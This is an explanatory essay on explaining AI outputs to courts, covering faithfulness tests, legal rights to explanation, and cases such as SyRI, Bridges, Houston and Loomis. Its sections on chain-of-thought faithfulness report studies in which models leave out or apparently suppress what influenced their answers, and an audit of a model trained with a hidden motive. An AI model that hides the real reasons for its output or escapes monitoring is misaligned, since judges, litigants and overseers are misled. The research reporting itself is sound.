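Software can explain an output by showing the past cases most similar to the present one, which requires a store of cases and a measure of similarity. Prajescu and Confalonieri distinguish normative examples, which come from the same category as the case, from comparative examples, which come from a neighbouring category. They warn that unexpected examples can confuse users. Software that compares whole categories rather than individual factors may also select a poor contrast.

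Comparing two similar cases can show which factor changed the output. For example, two defendants aged 22 and 24 might each have one missed hearing and a pending charge. The younger scores 6 and gets the label, while the older scores 5 and does not. Anyone who sees both cases can tell that they differ only in age, and can ask whether a court should treat the defendants differently for that reason. Neither defendant could raise this point from their own score alone.

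The method fails when the tool's measure of similarity differs from the law's, as in the two disputes over deposits for a flat and a car. It can also mislead less visibly, because a developer can attach a search for similar cases to any predictor, even one that never used those cases, and the list will look like the grounds for the prediction.

### Cited passages and arguments

A tool that summarises or researches can show the source of each statement. INACIA, the Brazilian system that labels cases by their legal merit, does something similar when it checks whether a complaint is admissible. The language model receives one criterion at a time, such as whether the complainant is entitled to file. It then writes search queries, runs them over the case documents, statutes, earlier decisions and internal rules, and writes a paragraph explaining how the documents it found support its answer (Pereira,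 Assumpcao and colleagues, *INACIA*, 2024).

A judge can check a citation without knowing anything about the model, which gives citations a practical advantage over other kinds of explanation. A careful reader will notice if the cited passage does not support the statement. If it does, the judge can rely on the passage, even if the model would have written the same statement without it.

A reader cannot notice that a passage is missing. INACIA first extracts text with a program for searchable files, and sends a document to a second program, which reads scanned images, when the first finds no searchable characters at all. On that description, a scanned letter with a typed electronic stamp might never reach the second program, because the stamp itself is searchable, and no citation could then point to the letter's contents. The first program also counts invalid characters, and Pereira and colleagues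 used that count to measure how well the extraction had worked. A court could ask for a similar figure next to each document on the judge's screen, to warn the judge when the tool may not have read it properly.

Argument-based explanations try to represent the dispute itself. In the form Prajescu and Confalonieri describe, a precedent becomes one rule that favours the claimant, one that favours the defendant, and a third that settles which prevails if both apply. The first two are defeasible, meaning they hold unless something stronger defeats them. Suppose a tenant claims back a deposit. The landlord argues that a stain on the carpet justifies keeping it, and the tenant produces a move-in inventory that already lists the stain. Software can settle this mechanically by accepting every argument that nothing attacks (the inventory), rejecting what that argument attacks (the stain), and reinstating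 whatever the rejected argument had defeated (the tenant's claim). The judge sees each step and can challenge any of them, for instance by doubting the date on the inventory.

Prajescu and Confalonieri think this is the best fit for law, where rules have exceptions and each side attacks the other's case. They compared methods but did not run a trial with judges, and they list validation in judicial settings among the open problems. They also acknowledge that translating the facts and the law into this form is complex. If a language model does the translating, readers of the map won't see any argument it leaves out. And if an opaque model has already decided the outcome, a map drawn afterwards is only a justification for it.

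### Faithfulness and its tests

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. A plausible explanation only has to sound right. The printed calculation for the points score is completely faithful because nothing else produces the score. For opaque models, Metikoš and Van Domselaar report that the legal scholars Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen call the usual techniques "fool's gold". They also warn that litigants may use their one chance to object on a factor that had little effect on the output.

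To test faithfulness, researchers change something and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. According to the attribution for the defendant with 7 points, replacing the two missed hearings with the average of 0.5 should lower the score by 3.0, and the score does fall to 4.

A language model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem step by step, takes more ingenuity to test. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four tests.

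| Test | What researchers do | Result that counts against the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Ask for the answer with no reasoning | The answer stays the same |
| Added mistakes | Insert an error into the reasoning | The answer stays the same |
| Paraphrase | Reword the reasoning but keep its meaning | The answer changes |
| Filler | Replace the reasoning with meaningless text | The answer stays the same |

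None of these is conclusive. A model may give the same answer with and without reasoning because the question was easy, and its reasoning may still describe a valid way to reach that answer.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training language models for consistency, describes a more direct test. Researchers find the factors that the chain of thought presents as decisive, change them in the question, and check whether the model then behaves as its reasoning implied. Suppose the small-claims tool ranks a precedent first and gives the tenant's written notice as the reason. A tester removes the notice from the file and runs the tool again. If the same precedent comes first, the notice was probably not decisive. It might still have been one of two reasons that were each sufficient, so a tester would want to repeat the test on many files before blaming the tool. *Position* also proposes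 using such tests to train models towards more faithful reasoning.

### How often stated reasons match the real ones

The figures that researchers quote most come from a test in which they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint must have influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so a judge should not assume that a long explanation is candid.

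Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 exam questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's size predicted this rate less well than its family and how its developers trained it, so a court cannot assume that a bigger model will give truer reasons.

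The type of influence mattered too. Models acknowledged only 53.9% of the hints in which someone suggested an answer to them. The nearest equivalent in court is a party's letter confidently asserting which precedent governs the dispute. Young also describes a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that acknowledges one kind of influence may therefore fail to acknowledge another.

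For judges, Young's most troubling result is that a keyword search found the acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the models' working text but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the influence and suppress the acknowledgment. Part of the gap may arise because answers are much shorter than the working and leave most things out. Either way, a judge who reads only the final answer sees the less informative text.

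These percentages are imprecise. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that classifiers hardly agreed better than chance on some of the hints that suggest an answer. The experiments used four-option exam questions rather than case files, so the rates for legal reasons could be higher or lower. They do establish that a fluent explanation often omits what changed the answer.

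Ordinary training may make the problem worse. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a result in which training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. If the same holds for legal tools, a provider that trains the small-claims tool by rewarding relevant suggestions could raise its 92% figure while making its stated reasons less trustworthy.

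According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that a model's stated reasoning can reveal unwanted behaviour even when it does not mirror the model's computation. This is a good argument for a provider that scans thousands of outputs, because only some of them need to be revealing. It is much weaker for a judge, who has one output and cannot tell whether its stated reasons are faithful.

### Translating a model's internal activity

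One response is to look at what happens inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability researchers have changed direction. Their long-term aim of fully explaining the mechanisms of neural networks has proved difficult, and they now favour work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that written reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey is more optimistic about translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on its deployed models, though the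 team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such tool. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between reading its input and producing its output. The researchers train one copy of the model to turn an activation into a passage of text, and another copy to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. The text scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original. This score provides a check that an ordinary written explanation lacks.

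Anthropic tested the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive. Automated auditors using the tool, without access to the data that had implanted the motive, identified it in only 12% to 15% of attempts, but with other tools they did so in less than 3%. The translations can also be wrong. One referred to a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the input. A reader can catch that kind of error by checking the input, but cannot check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in the translations and seeks independent confirmation before trusting them.

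In its technical paper on the method, Anthropic also warns that explanations may be unfaithful, since the copy that writes the text is itself a black box and might describe structure that the activation does not contain. Each activation needs about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of explanation, and the researchers find it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens, perhaps 20 pages. Many case files are longer. A provider would also need access to the numbers inside the model, which a company that rents a model over the internet does not normally have. For now, the method is more useful to firms that build language models than to a judge reading a summary.

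### What ADELE and INACIA show their users

ADELE, the pilot for Italian and Bulgarian judges, predates most of this work. The University of Bologna dates its final version to April 2023 and says ADELE predicts outcomes, extracts arguments, analyses citation networks, finds similar cases, and produces keywords and summaries. Judges and court staff tried it at events in both countries. In February 2026, the Greek Ministry of Justice still listed it as a pilot for cases on intellectual property and value added tax.

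ADELE provides only a general explanation of how it works, so a judge who gets a prediction that the taxpayer will lose has to turn to the similar cases and the arguments that ADELE has extracted. The judge may learn a good deal about the law from them, but they do not identify which feature of the new case produced the prediction. A judge who treats them as the reasoning behind the prediction is assuming a connection that ADELE does not show.

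INACIA's users are auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, which oversees federal spending. They draft recommendations for a panel of judges. Pereira and colleagues describe a proof-of-concept version and estimate that a case takes an auditor about 30 hours and costs about $1,750, while INACIA takes less than 20 minutes and costs an initial $10, before human review. An auditor with a backlog therefore has a strong incentive to accept the text INACIA produces.

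INACIA explains its conclusions on merit and on urgency differently. For merit, the language model searches statutes and past decisions, then labels each allegation separately. It then receives the labeled allegations and must write a paragraph of reasons before deciding the case as a whole. Because the reasons come first, they can influence the decision, but they may not. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites work by Esakkiraja and colleagues (2026) in which models had settled on an answer before they wrote any reasoning. In INACIA, the earlier labels may also almost entirely determine the decision.

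To assess urgency, the language model checks whether a contract is already signed or active, and whether some event has delayed, cancelled or blocked it. Fixed rules written by the developers then decide the question. If either fact is present, there is no danger in delay. The model then drafts the explanation from that decision and a statement of the rules. This approach is the more trustworthy of the two, even though the reasons are written after the decision, because anyone can check the text against the rules that decided the matter, and the findings cite the numbers of the supporting documents. The main weakness is that the model can misread the documents. If it mistakes an unsigned draft for a signed contract, the result will be a wrong decision with a confident, coherent explanation.

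Pereira and colleagues built a set of 122 decided cases and tested only INACIA's final recommendations. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, made a checklist from the human auditor's text and counted how many items INACIA's text contained. A recommendation could pass even if its stated reasons had nothing to do with how the system reached it, so the test is not evidence that those reasons are faithful.

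### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin opposes using black boxes for most high-stakes decisions. She argues that so-called explanations of opaque models are approximations, and that tools for predicting reoffending should be intrinsically interpretable, meaning simple enough for people to follow directly. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett has joined her in arguing for such "glass box" models in criminal justice. With the points score, a defendant can redo the sum, find the hearing that was recorded wrongly in the register and show what difference it makes, and no estimate of the factors' shares can replace that check.

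Metikoš and Van Domselaar set out objections to a rule in favour of simple models. Such a rule might reduce accuracy, because a complex model may find patterns that a simple one cannot represent. Good simple models can also take more work to build, which matters to courts with small budgets. Applied strictly, the rule could exclude language models from legal proceedings entirely. Rudin responds to the accuracy objection with an empirical claim that interpretable models can predict reoffending as well as opaque ones. Metikoš and Van Domselaar accept that simplicity does not always reduce accuracy. They also note that simplicity depends on size, since a system of plain rules can become unreadable if it has enough of them.

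A court should care about the errors that remain after a judge has reviewed the output, though both sides tend to compare the accuracy of the models. Suppose that a points score is wrong in 24 cases out of 100 and an opaque model in 20. If judges catch a third of the score's errors, because a wrong entry is visible in the sum, 16 remain. If they also catch only a tenth of the opaque model's errors, 18 remain, and the less accurate tool serves the court better. If judges catch no errors from either tool, the opaque model is better. Some errors will survive any review, because a prediction can fail even when every fact behind it is right.

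INACIA's treatment of urgency suggests a compromise in which a language model finds the facts and readable rules determine the outcome. Young describes a similar idea from Lyu and colleagues, who have a model translate a question into computer code and then run the code, so that readers can see the reasoning that produced the answer. The approach suits questions that people can state formally, such as whether a claim was filed too late, but the judge still has to check the model's account of the facts.

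## What affected people and reviewing courts can demand to know

Litigants who doubt the small-claims tool can learn only what someone discloses about it, so their legal rights to information matter a great deal. A judge with doubts can close the tool and read the file. But courts face a similar difficulty to litigants when they must rule on a system that a ministry, a police force or one of the parties has used, because its maker may be the only one who knows how it works.

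### How much explanation data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that are made solely by automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Article 15 entitles a person who faces such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading judgment on that phrase from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets the GDPR for all member states.

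The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had concluded from an automated assessment that she could not afford it. When CK asked for an explanation, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Viennese court that later referred the case, the score it sent her showed very good credit standing, contradicting the assessment behind the refusal.

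The Viennese court appointed an expert, who listed what CK would need: the data the company had used, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply other scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation against them.

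The CJEU did not adopt the list. It held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form that let her understand which of her data the company had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow them. The company could not avoid explaining its system by arguing that it was too complex. The CJEU suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation).

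To test this standard, suppose a court's website automatically decides whether to waive court fees. It gives an applicant 2 points for a monthly income above €1,500, 2 points for savings above €5,000 and 1 point for owning a car, and refuses anyone with 5 points or more. An applicant with a monthly income of €1,560, savings of €5,200 and a car has 5 points and is refused.

| What the court tells the applicant | Does it meet the CJEU's standard? |
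|---|---|
| "The system gave your financial data equal weighting." | No. It does not identify the data, and it is false because the factors carry different points. |
| The program's source code and a record of every step | No. Few applicants could understand it. |
| "The system is right in 92 of every 100 cases." | No. It does not explain how the system reached this result. |
| "We used your income, your savings and the fact that you own a car. With savings of €5,000 or less, you would have received the waiver." | Probably. It identifies the data and shows what would have changed the result. |

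The last explanation is still incomplete. If the website recorded the applicant's income wrongly, correcting the error would also have reversed the refusal, but the notice mentions only savings. A better notice would show all the points. The CJEU objected to complex formulas, but most applicants could follow a sum of three numbers.

The words "actually applied" in effect legally require explanations to be faithful. The company that assessed CK also had to explain how its real assessment had reached a different result from the one it sent her. But the CJEU did not give her the comparison scores that would have let her check the explanation. She could use a separate part of Article 15 to check her personal data, but not to check whether the company had described its method truthfully. Her case came to light because a good score contradicted a refusal, so a false explanation that agreed with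 the refusal might have gone unnoticed.

Dun & Bradstreet Austria also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where that would reveal a business secret. The CJEU rejected any such general exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see.

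This remedy is slow. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still litigating over what the company had to tell her. The remedy would also work differently inside the justice system, because the GDPR bars data protection authorities from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity. A litigant would need another court, or a special body within the judiciary, to examine the secret.

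### Which rights reach a tool that only assists a judge

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing. Metikoš and Van Domselaar conclude that in courts it would apply only to "robot judges", whereas most judicial AI supports a human judge. The right would cover the fee-waiver website but normally not the small-claims tool.

There may be an exception for scores. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a guide by the law firm Arthur Cox, the CJEU held in its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. A litigant could argue that a risk score becomes a decision in the same way when a judge relies on it heavily. This would be hard to prove, because a judge who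 agreed with a score in 95 of 100 cases might be following it or might have reached the same view from the files. Criminal defendants would face a further difficulty, because a separate EU directive largely replaces the GDPR in criminal matters.

Article 86 of the AI Act fits assisting tools better. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The small-claims tool would qualify because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers systems that help judges apply the law to a case (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025, *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*). A transcription program probably would not. Article 86 may have little effect in courts until the rules for high-risk systems apply, which is expected mostly from December 2027.

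Under Article 86, an affected person can obtain an explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Suppose the small-claims tool leaves a respondent's scanned letter out of its summary, and the judge overlooks the letter too. The court might answer a request for an explanation: "The tool summarised the file and suggested three precedents. The judge considered them and found that you had not disputed the debt." This describes the tool's role and the main element of the decision. The respondent, whose letter disputed the debt, would see that something had gone wrong but would have to guess that the summary was the cause.

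A court could read "role" more broadly, to include what the summary contained and whether the judge relied on it. This would serve the purpose stated in recital 171 of the Act, which is to let people exercise their rights, and would match the CJEU's approach to the GDPR. It would also require the court administration, which usually has the duty, to cooperate with the judge, because only the judge knows how much weight the summary carried.

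Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial, applies to criminal charges and disputes over civil rights whether or not a court uses AI. Judges have to give reasons for their decisions, and the parties are entitled to adversarial proceedings, which Metikoš and Van Domselaar say require disclosure of all relevant documentation the court holds. They found no case law on what either requirement means for judicial AI.

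The duty to give reasons concerns the judge's reasons. A judgment can satisfy it by explaining why a precedent applies, without mentioning that a tool suggested the precedent, and a party can contest that explanation on appeal. The adversarial principle could require more, depending on whether the AI output is more like an expert report or a clerk's note to the judge. Parties normally see expert reports and can comment on them, while courts usually keep clerks' notes internal. A risk score that introduces a new assessment of the defendant resembles an expert report. A summary of papers that both parties already have is more like a clerk's note, but the comparison weakens if the summary contains a claim that appears nowhere in the file, because the judge may be relying on material that neither party has seen.

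| Right | Does it reach a tool that only assists a judge? | What the litigant can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Usually not, but perhaps if the judge draws strongly on a score | How the system used their data to reach the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, if the tool is high-risk | The tool's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Article 6 ECHR, reasoned judgment | Yes, because it covers the judgment itself | The judge's reasons |
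| Article 6 ECHR, adversarial proceedings | Probably for a risk score; unsettled for summaries | The material, with a chance to comment on it |

Whether judges must also announce their own use of AI, without anyone asking, is mostly a matter for court policies.

### What an explanation is for

These laws leave much open. Metikoš and Van Domselaar ask whether an explanation should describe the system in general or the specific output, whether it must be faithful or only plausible, and whether a court should choose a more interpretable system even if it is less accurate. They argue that the answers depend on why litigants should be able to contest AI, and they look for reasons in theories of procedural justice, which concern what makes a legal procedure fair. The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" partly answers the faithfulness question for the GDPR, but Article 86 has no comparable wording.

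| Theory | Why litigants should be able to contest | General or specific? | Faithful or plausible? | Interpretable even if less accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | To reduce the total cost of errors and procedures | Specific for finding errors in a case, if worth the cost | Faithful, if worth the cost | Only if total costs do not rise |
| Rights-based, about outcomes | To protect the right to a correct decision | Specific | Faithful | No, if more decisions would be wrong |
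| Rights-based, about dignity | To take part as a rational person | Specific | Plausible can be enough | Not required |
| Relational | To have a voice and be treated as an equal | Specific and understandable | Plausible can be enough | Not required |

For the utilitarian theory, Metikoš and Van Domselaar use Richard Posner's economic account, in which a good procedure minimises the sum of error costs and direct costs. Suppose a court hears 10,000 small claims a year and the tool causes a wrong result in 200 of them, each costing society €500, or €100,000 in total. If explaining the tool's output costs €6 per case, or €60,000 in total, the explanations save money overall only if they prevent more than 60% of the errors. Litigants are unlikely to catch that many, and would catch fewer if the explanations were unfaithful.

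The calculation changes if many errors have the same cause. One respondent who discovers that the tool skips scanned letters with typed stamps could lead the provider to fix the fault for everyone. If that fault caused 130 of the 200 errors, a single successful challenge would prevent 65% of them. Metikoš and Van Domselaar similarly note that a tool's errors reach many litigants at once, whereas one bad judge affects fewer. But under this calculation, there is still no reason to give an explanation to a litigant whose challenge would cost more than it saves.

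The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a person has a right to win if the law is on their side, even if society loses overall. But he thought a democracy may decide how much courts spend on accuracy, provided that it spreads the risk of a wrong decision equally. This condition is a problem for the small-claims tool, because people who file on paper bear four times the risk of an irrelevant suggestion and may well be those least able to challenge it. Under a theory that counts only total errors, this disparity would not matter.

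Both the utilitarian and the Dworkinian theories value explanations mainly for correcting errors, so both are open to the objection that the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale call the "transparency fallacy". Few litigants or lawyers have the skills to audit an AI system, so most could not use an explanation of one to correct errors. The objection is strongest against technical explanations, since a respondent needs no training to notice that a summary omits their letter.

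Dignitarian theories hold that courts should consult litigants as rational people, and that ignoring them is wrong even when the outcome is right. John Zerilli and colleagues argue that demanding completely faithful explanations from machines applies a double standard. Upbringing or mood may influence a judge, but parties contest the reasons in the judgment without asking for its psychological causes. On this view, a plausible explanation gives a litigant enough to contest the decision.

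The comparison works for a judge's own reasons but is much weaker for a model's. A judge is accountable for the reasons they give, and an appeal court can overturn a decision whose reason is bad. A language model's stated reason need not constrain its next output. Metikoš and Van Domselaar give the example of a profiling system that discriminates by ethnicity but comes with an explanation that it is unbiased. The litigant could discuss that explanation at length, which would make the system look legitimate.

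Relational theories start from how institutions treat people. Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie, who developed this approach to procedural justice, define "voice" as the willingness of authorities to listen attentively even when the person cannot influence the outcome. A litigant who asks how a system applied the benefit rules to them and is told that a neural network breaks text into tokens has no voice in this sense. Relational theories therefore give plain language more weight than other theories do. Their weakness is that a considerate, readable but false explanation could make people feel respected without correcting the error.

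Metikoš and Van Domselaar combine the relational concern for real litigants, who have unequal time, money and knowledge, and the Dworkinian concern for correct outcomes. They conclude that litigants need specific and faithful explanations, which may require intrinsically interpretable systems and sometimes some loss of accuracy. They hope informed litigants would make up for that loss by catching errors, but they offer no measurements. They also accept that individual litigants should not be the only check on a court's AI.

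The argument for requiring a faithful account of how a model produced its output is strong when the output is a score that a litigant cannot otherwise test. It is weaker for a summary, because a litigant who receives the summary can compare it with the file. For summaries, a rule requiring disclosure of the output would probably help more.

### Missing documents in SyRI, Bridges and Houston

Judges also review systems that other public bodies use, and need evidence that those bodies may not have. In three well-known cases, from the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States, the court ruled against the public body or sent the claim to trial because the body could not show enough about its system. None of the courts found that the system was inaccurate or biased.

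SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) was a Dutch government system that combined data from several agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. Civil society organisations sued the state, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. The claimants suspected that SyRI used self-learning techniques. The state denied this, and the court could not check the denial. The legislation also gave people no general right to be told that SyRI had processed their data or flagged them as a risk. The court declared the relevant provisions non-binding, and the state did not appeal.

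The Bridges case concerned South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition cameras, which compared the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged this use and won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. The police's policies did not properly limit whom officers could put on the list or where they could use the cameras. As a result, the data protection impact assessment, which the law requires for high-risk processing of personal data, was also deficient.

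The court also held that the police had breached their duty to consider equality because they had never tried to establish whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had withheld details of its training data as commercially sensitive. The judges found this understandable but held that it did not relieve the police of their duty, which they could not delegate.

A police witness had seen no sign of bias in the system's matches, but the system deleted the data of everyone it did not match, so nobody knew who else had walked past. Equal numbers of false matches could therefore hide unequal rates. If the system wrongly matched ten white people and ten Black people out of 9,000 white and 1,000 Black passers-by, the false match rate would be about 0.1% for white people and 1% for Black people. Deleting the data protected privacy but also removed the figures needed to check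 for bias. The judges declared that the police had acted unlawfully but did not ban the technology. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software for differences between groups, which supplied some of the missing evidence.

The school district in Houston, Texas, used a statistical model called EVAAS to rate teachers by the progress of their students' test scores, and could dismiss teachers with low ratings. The software company SAS kept the calculations secret from the teachers and the district, which admitted that it did not check the scores. An expert for the teachers had much more access to the software than any teacher, but still could not reproduce the ratings. The district also resisted correcting individual errors, because a change to one teacher's score could affect the others.

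In May 2017 a federal court rejected most of the teachers' claims but allowed one to go to trial, over whether the district had denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. He reasoned that if a public agency uses a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secrets intact. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them.

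| Case | What was missing | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| SyRI | The risk model, its indicators and any means of checking the state's description | Declared the legislation non-binding |
| Bridges | An adequate impact assessment, evidence about bias and clear limits on use | Declared that the police had acted unlawfully |
| Houston | The calculations and data that a teacher would need to check a score | Allowed the due process claim to go to trial |

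Under the CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, trade secrets can go to a court, which decides what the person sees. In Bridges and Houston, by contrast, the secrets could stay secret, but the public body bore the consequences of relying on a system it could not vouch for. This gives a court administration a strong reason to secure access to test data and documentation before it signs a contract, since the supplier may have no obligation to help afterwards. Not all courts take this approach. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider a proprietary risk score, subject to written warnings.

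### Proposed Rule 707 and AI evidence from a party

A party can also offer an AI system's output as evidence. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. The rule clearly covers an expert who relies on AI, but it's less clear what happens when a non-expert witness repeats an AI's output. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) describes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. No federal rule squarely prevents such testimony.

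Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap, but it is not in force and may never be. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, published a version for comment in August 2025. In May 2026 it declined to advance the proposal and rewrote it for further study. That month, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee heard from technology experts in October. On 3 November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

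The redraft would apply to AI output that a party offers without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The party would have to give reasonable notice and establish that the output will help the judge or jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that reliable principles and methods produced it, and that the system applied them reliably to the case. Establishing this would ordinarily take an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

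The committee's own example is facial recognition that reaches the court through a witness who merely "pressed the button". Under the redraft, the side offering the match would normally need an expert who could show that the software works on images like the one in the case. The draft's explanatory note lists what the judge would usually consider:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case;
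- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether independent bodies have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it;
- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how and why the process works.

This list resembles the evidence that the judges in SyRI, Bridges and Houston were missing. The main difference from EU law is in how the note treats systems that nobody can explain. It advises judges to exclude the output of such a system in most cases, but a party could overcome the problem by having an expert describe the training and by showing a low error rate in validation studies. The CJEU allows no such substitute when someone seeks an explanation of a decision about them. Rule 707 concerns whether evidence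 is reliable enough to use, while the GDPR is meant to let a person contest a result. A defendant who says that the software matched the wrong face can dispute a low error rate, but that rate doesn't explain the match.

Critics disagree about whether the rule would be too broad or too narrow. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports the American Association for Justice's fear that the published version could cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others objected that it would not cover disputed material whose source denies using AI. The cost of experts could also favour wealthier parties, but without the rule a poor defendant might face AI evidence that nobody has had to justify.

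The redraft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence, which answers some of the complaints about breadth. But according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the experts at the October meeting struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. A party would therefore have trouble knowing when it had to bring an expert.

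There is also disagreement about which existing rule is the better model. Bellin's *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution* uses the hearsay rule, which generally excludes statements made out of court. The Advisory Committee thinks that rule probably does not apply, because its usual remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The comparison with expert evidence usefully directs attention to testing, but it does less to help a party find out what someone asked the system, which can matter just as much with a chatbot.

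Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has proposed specific rules for AI-generated evidence. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), by a member of the subcommittee that worked on the proposal, describes a duty to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts (the instructions a user gave it). With the prompts, an opposing party could ask the system the same question in different words and see whether the answer changes, if the same version is still available. In November 2026 the proposal was with the province's Attorney General. The Toronto Lawyers' Association had argued that the existing rules could already cover AI-generated evidence.

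## What judges and lay users do with explanations

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court expected that a written list of a risk score's weaknesses would help judges give the score the right weight. Much of the case for explaining AI to courts depends on predictions like this, and researchers have since tested several of them on lay people, law students and sitting judges.

### The Loomis warnings

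The risk score came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Loomis's presentence report showed his COMPAS scores as bar charts and listed 21 questions and answers about matters such as earlier arrests. Northpointe, the developer, kept secret how the tool weighed the answers. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk tools, which the judge said suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend".

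Loomis objected that he could not test the COMPAS calculation because he could not see it. The Supreme Court replied that he could check the answers used in the calculation and argue against the scores, and it allowed judges to go on using COMPAS within limits. A judge may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must state these limits, along with five cautions.

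| Caution | What a judge can do with it |
|---|---|
| The developer has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors or determines scores. | Little in a particular case |
| Scores rest on group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk individual. | Look for facts that set this defendant apart from the group |
| Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk. | Doubt a minority defendant's high score, without knowing how far to correct it |
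| COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change. | Ask whether a local study now exists |
| The developer designed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing. | Keep the score out of questions about punishment |

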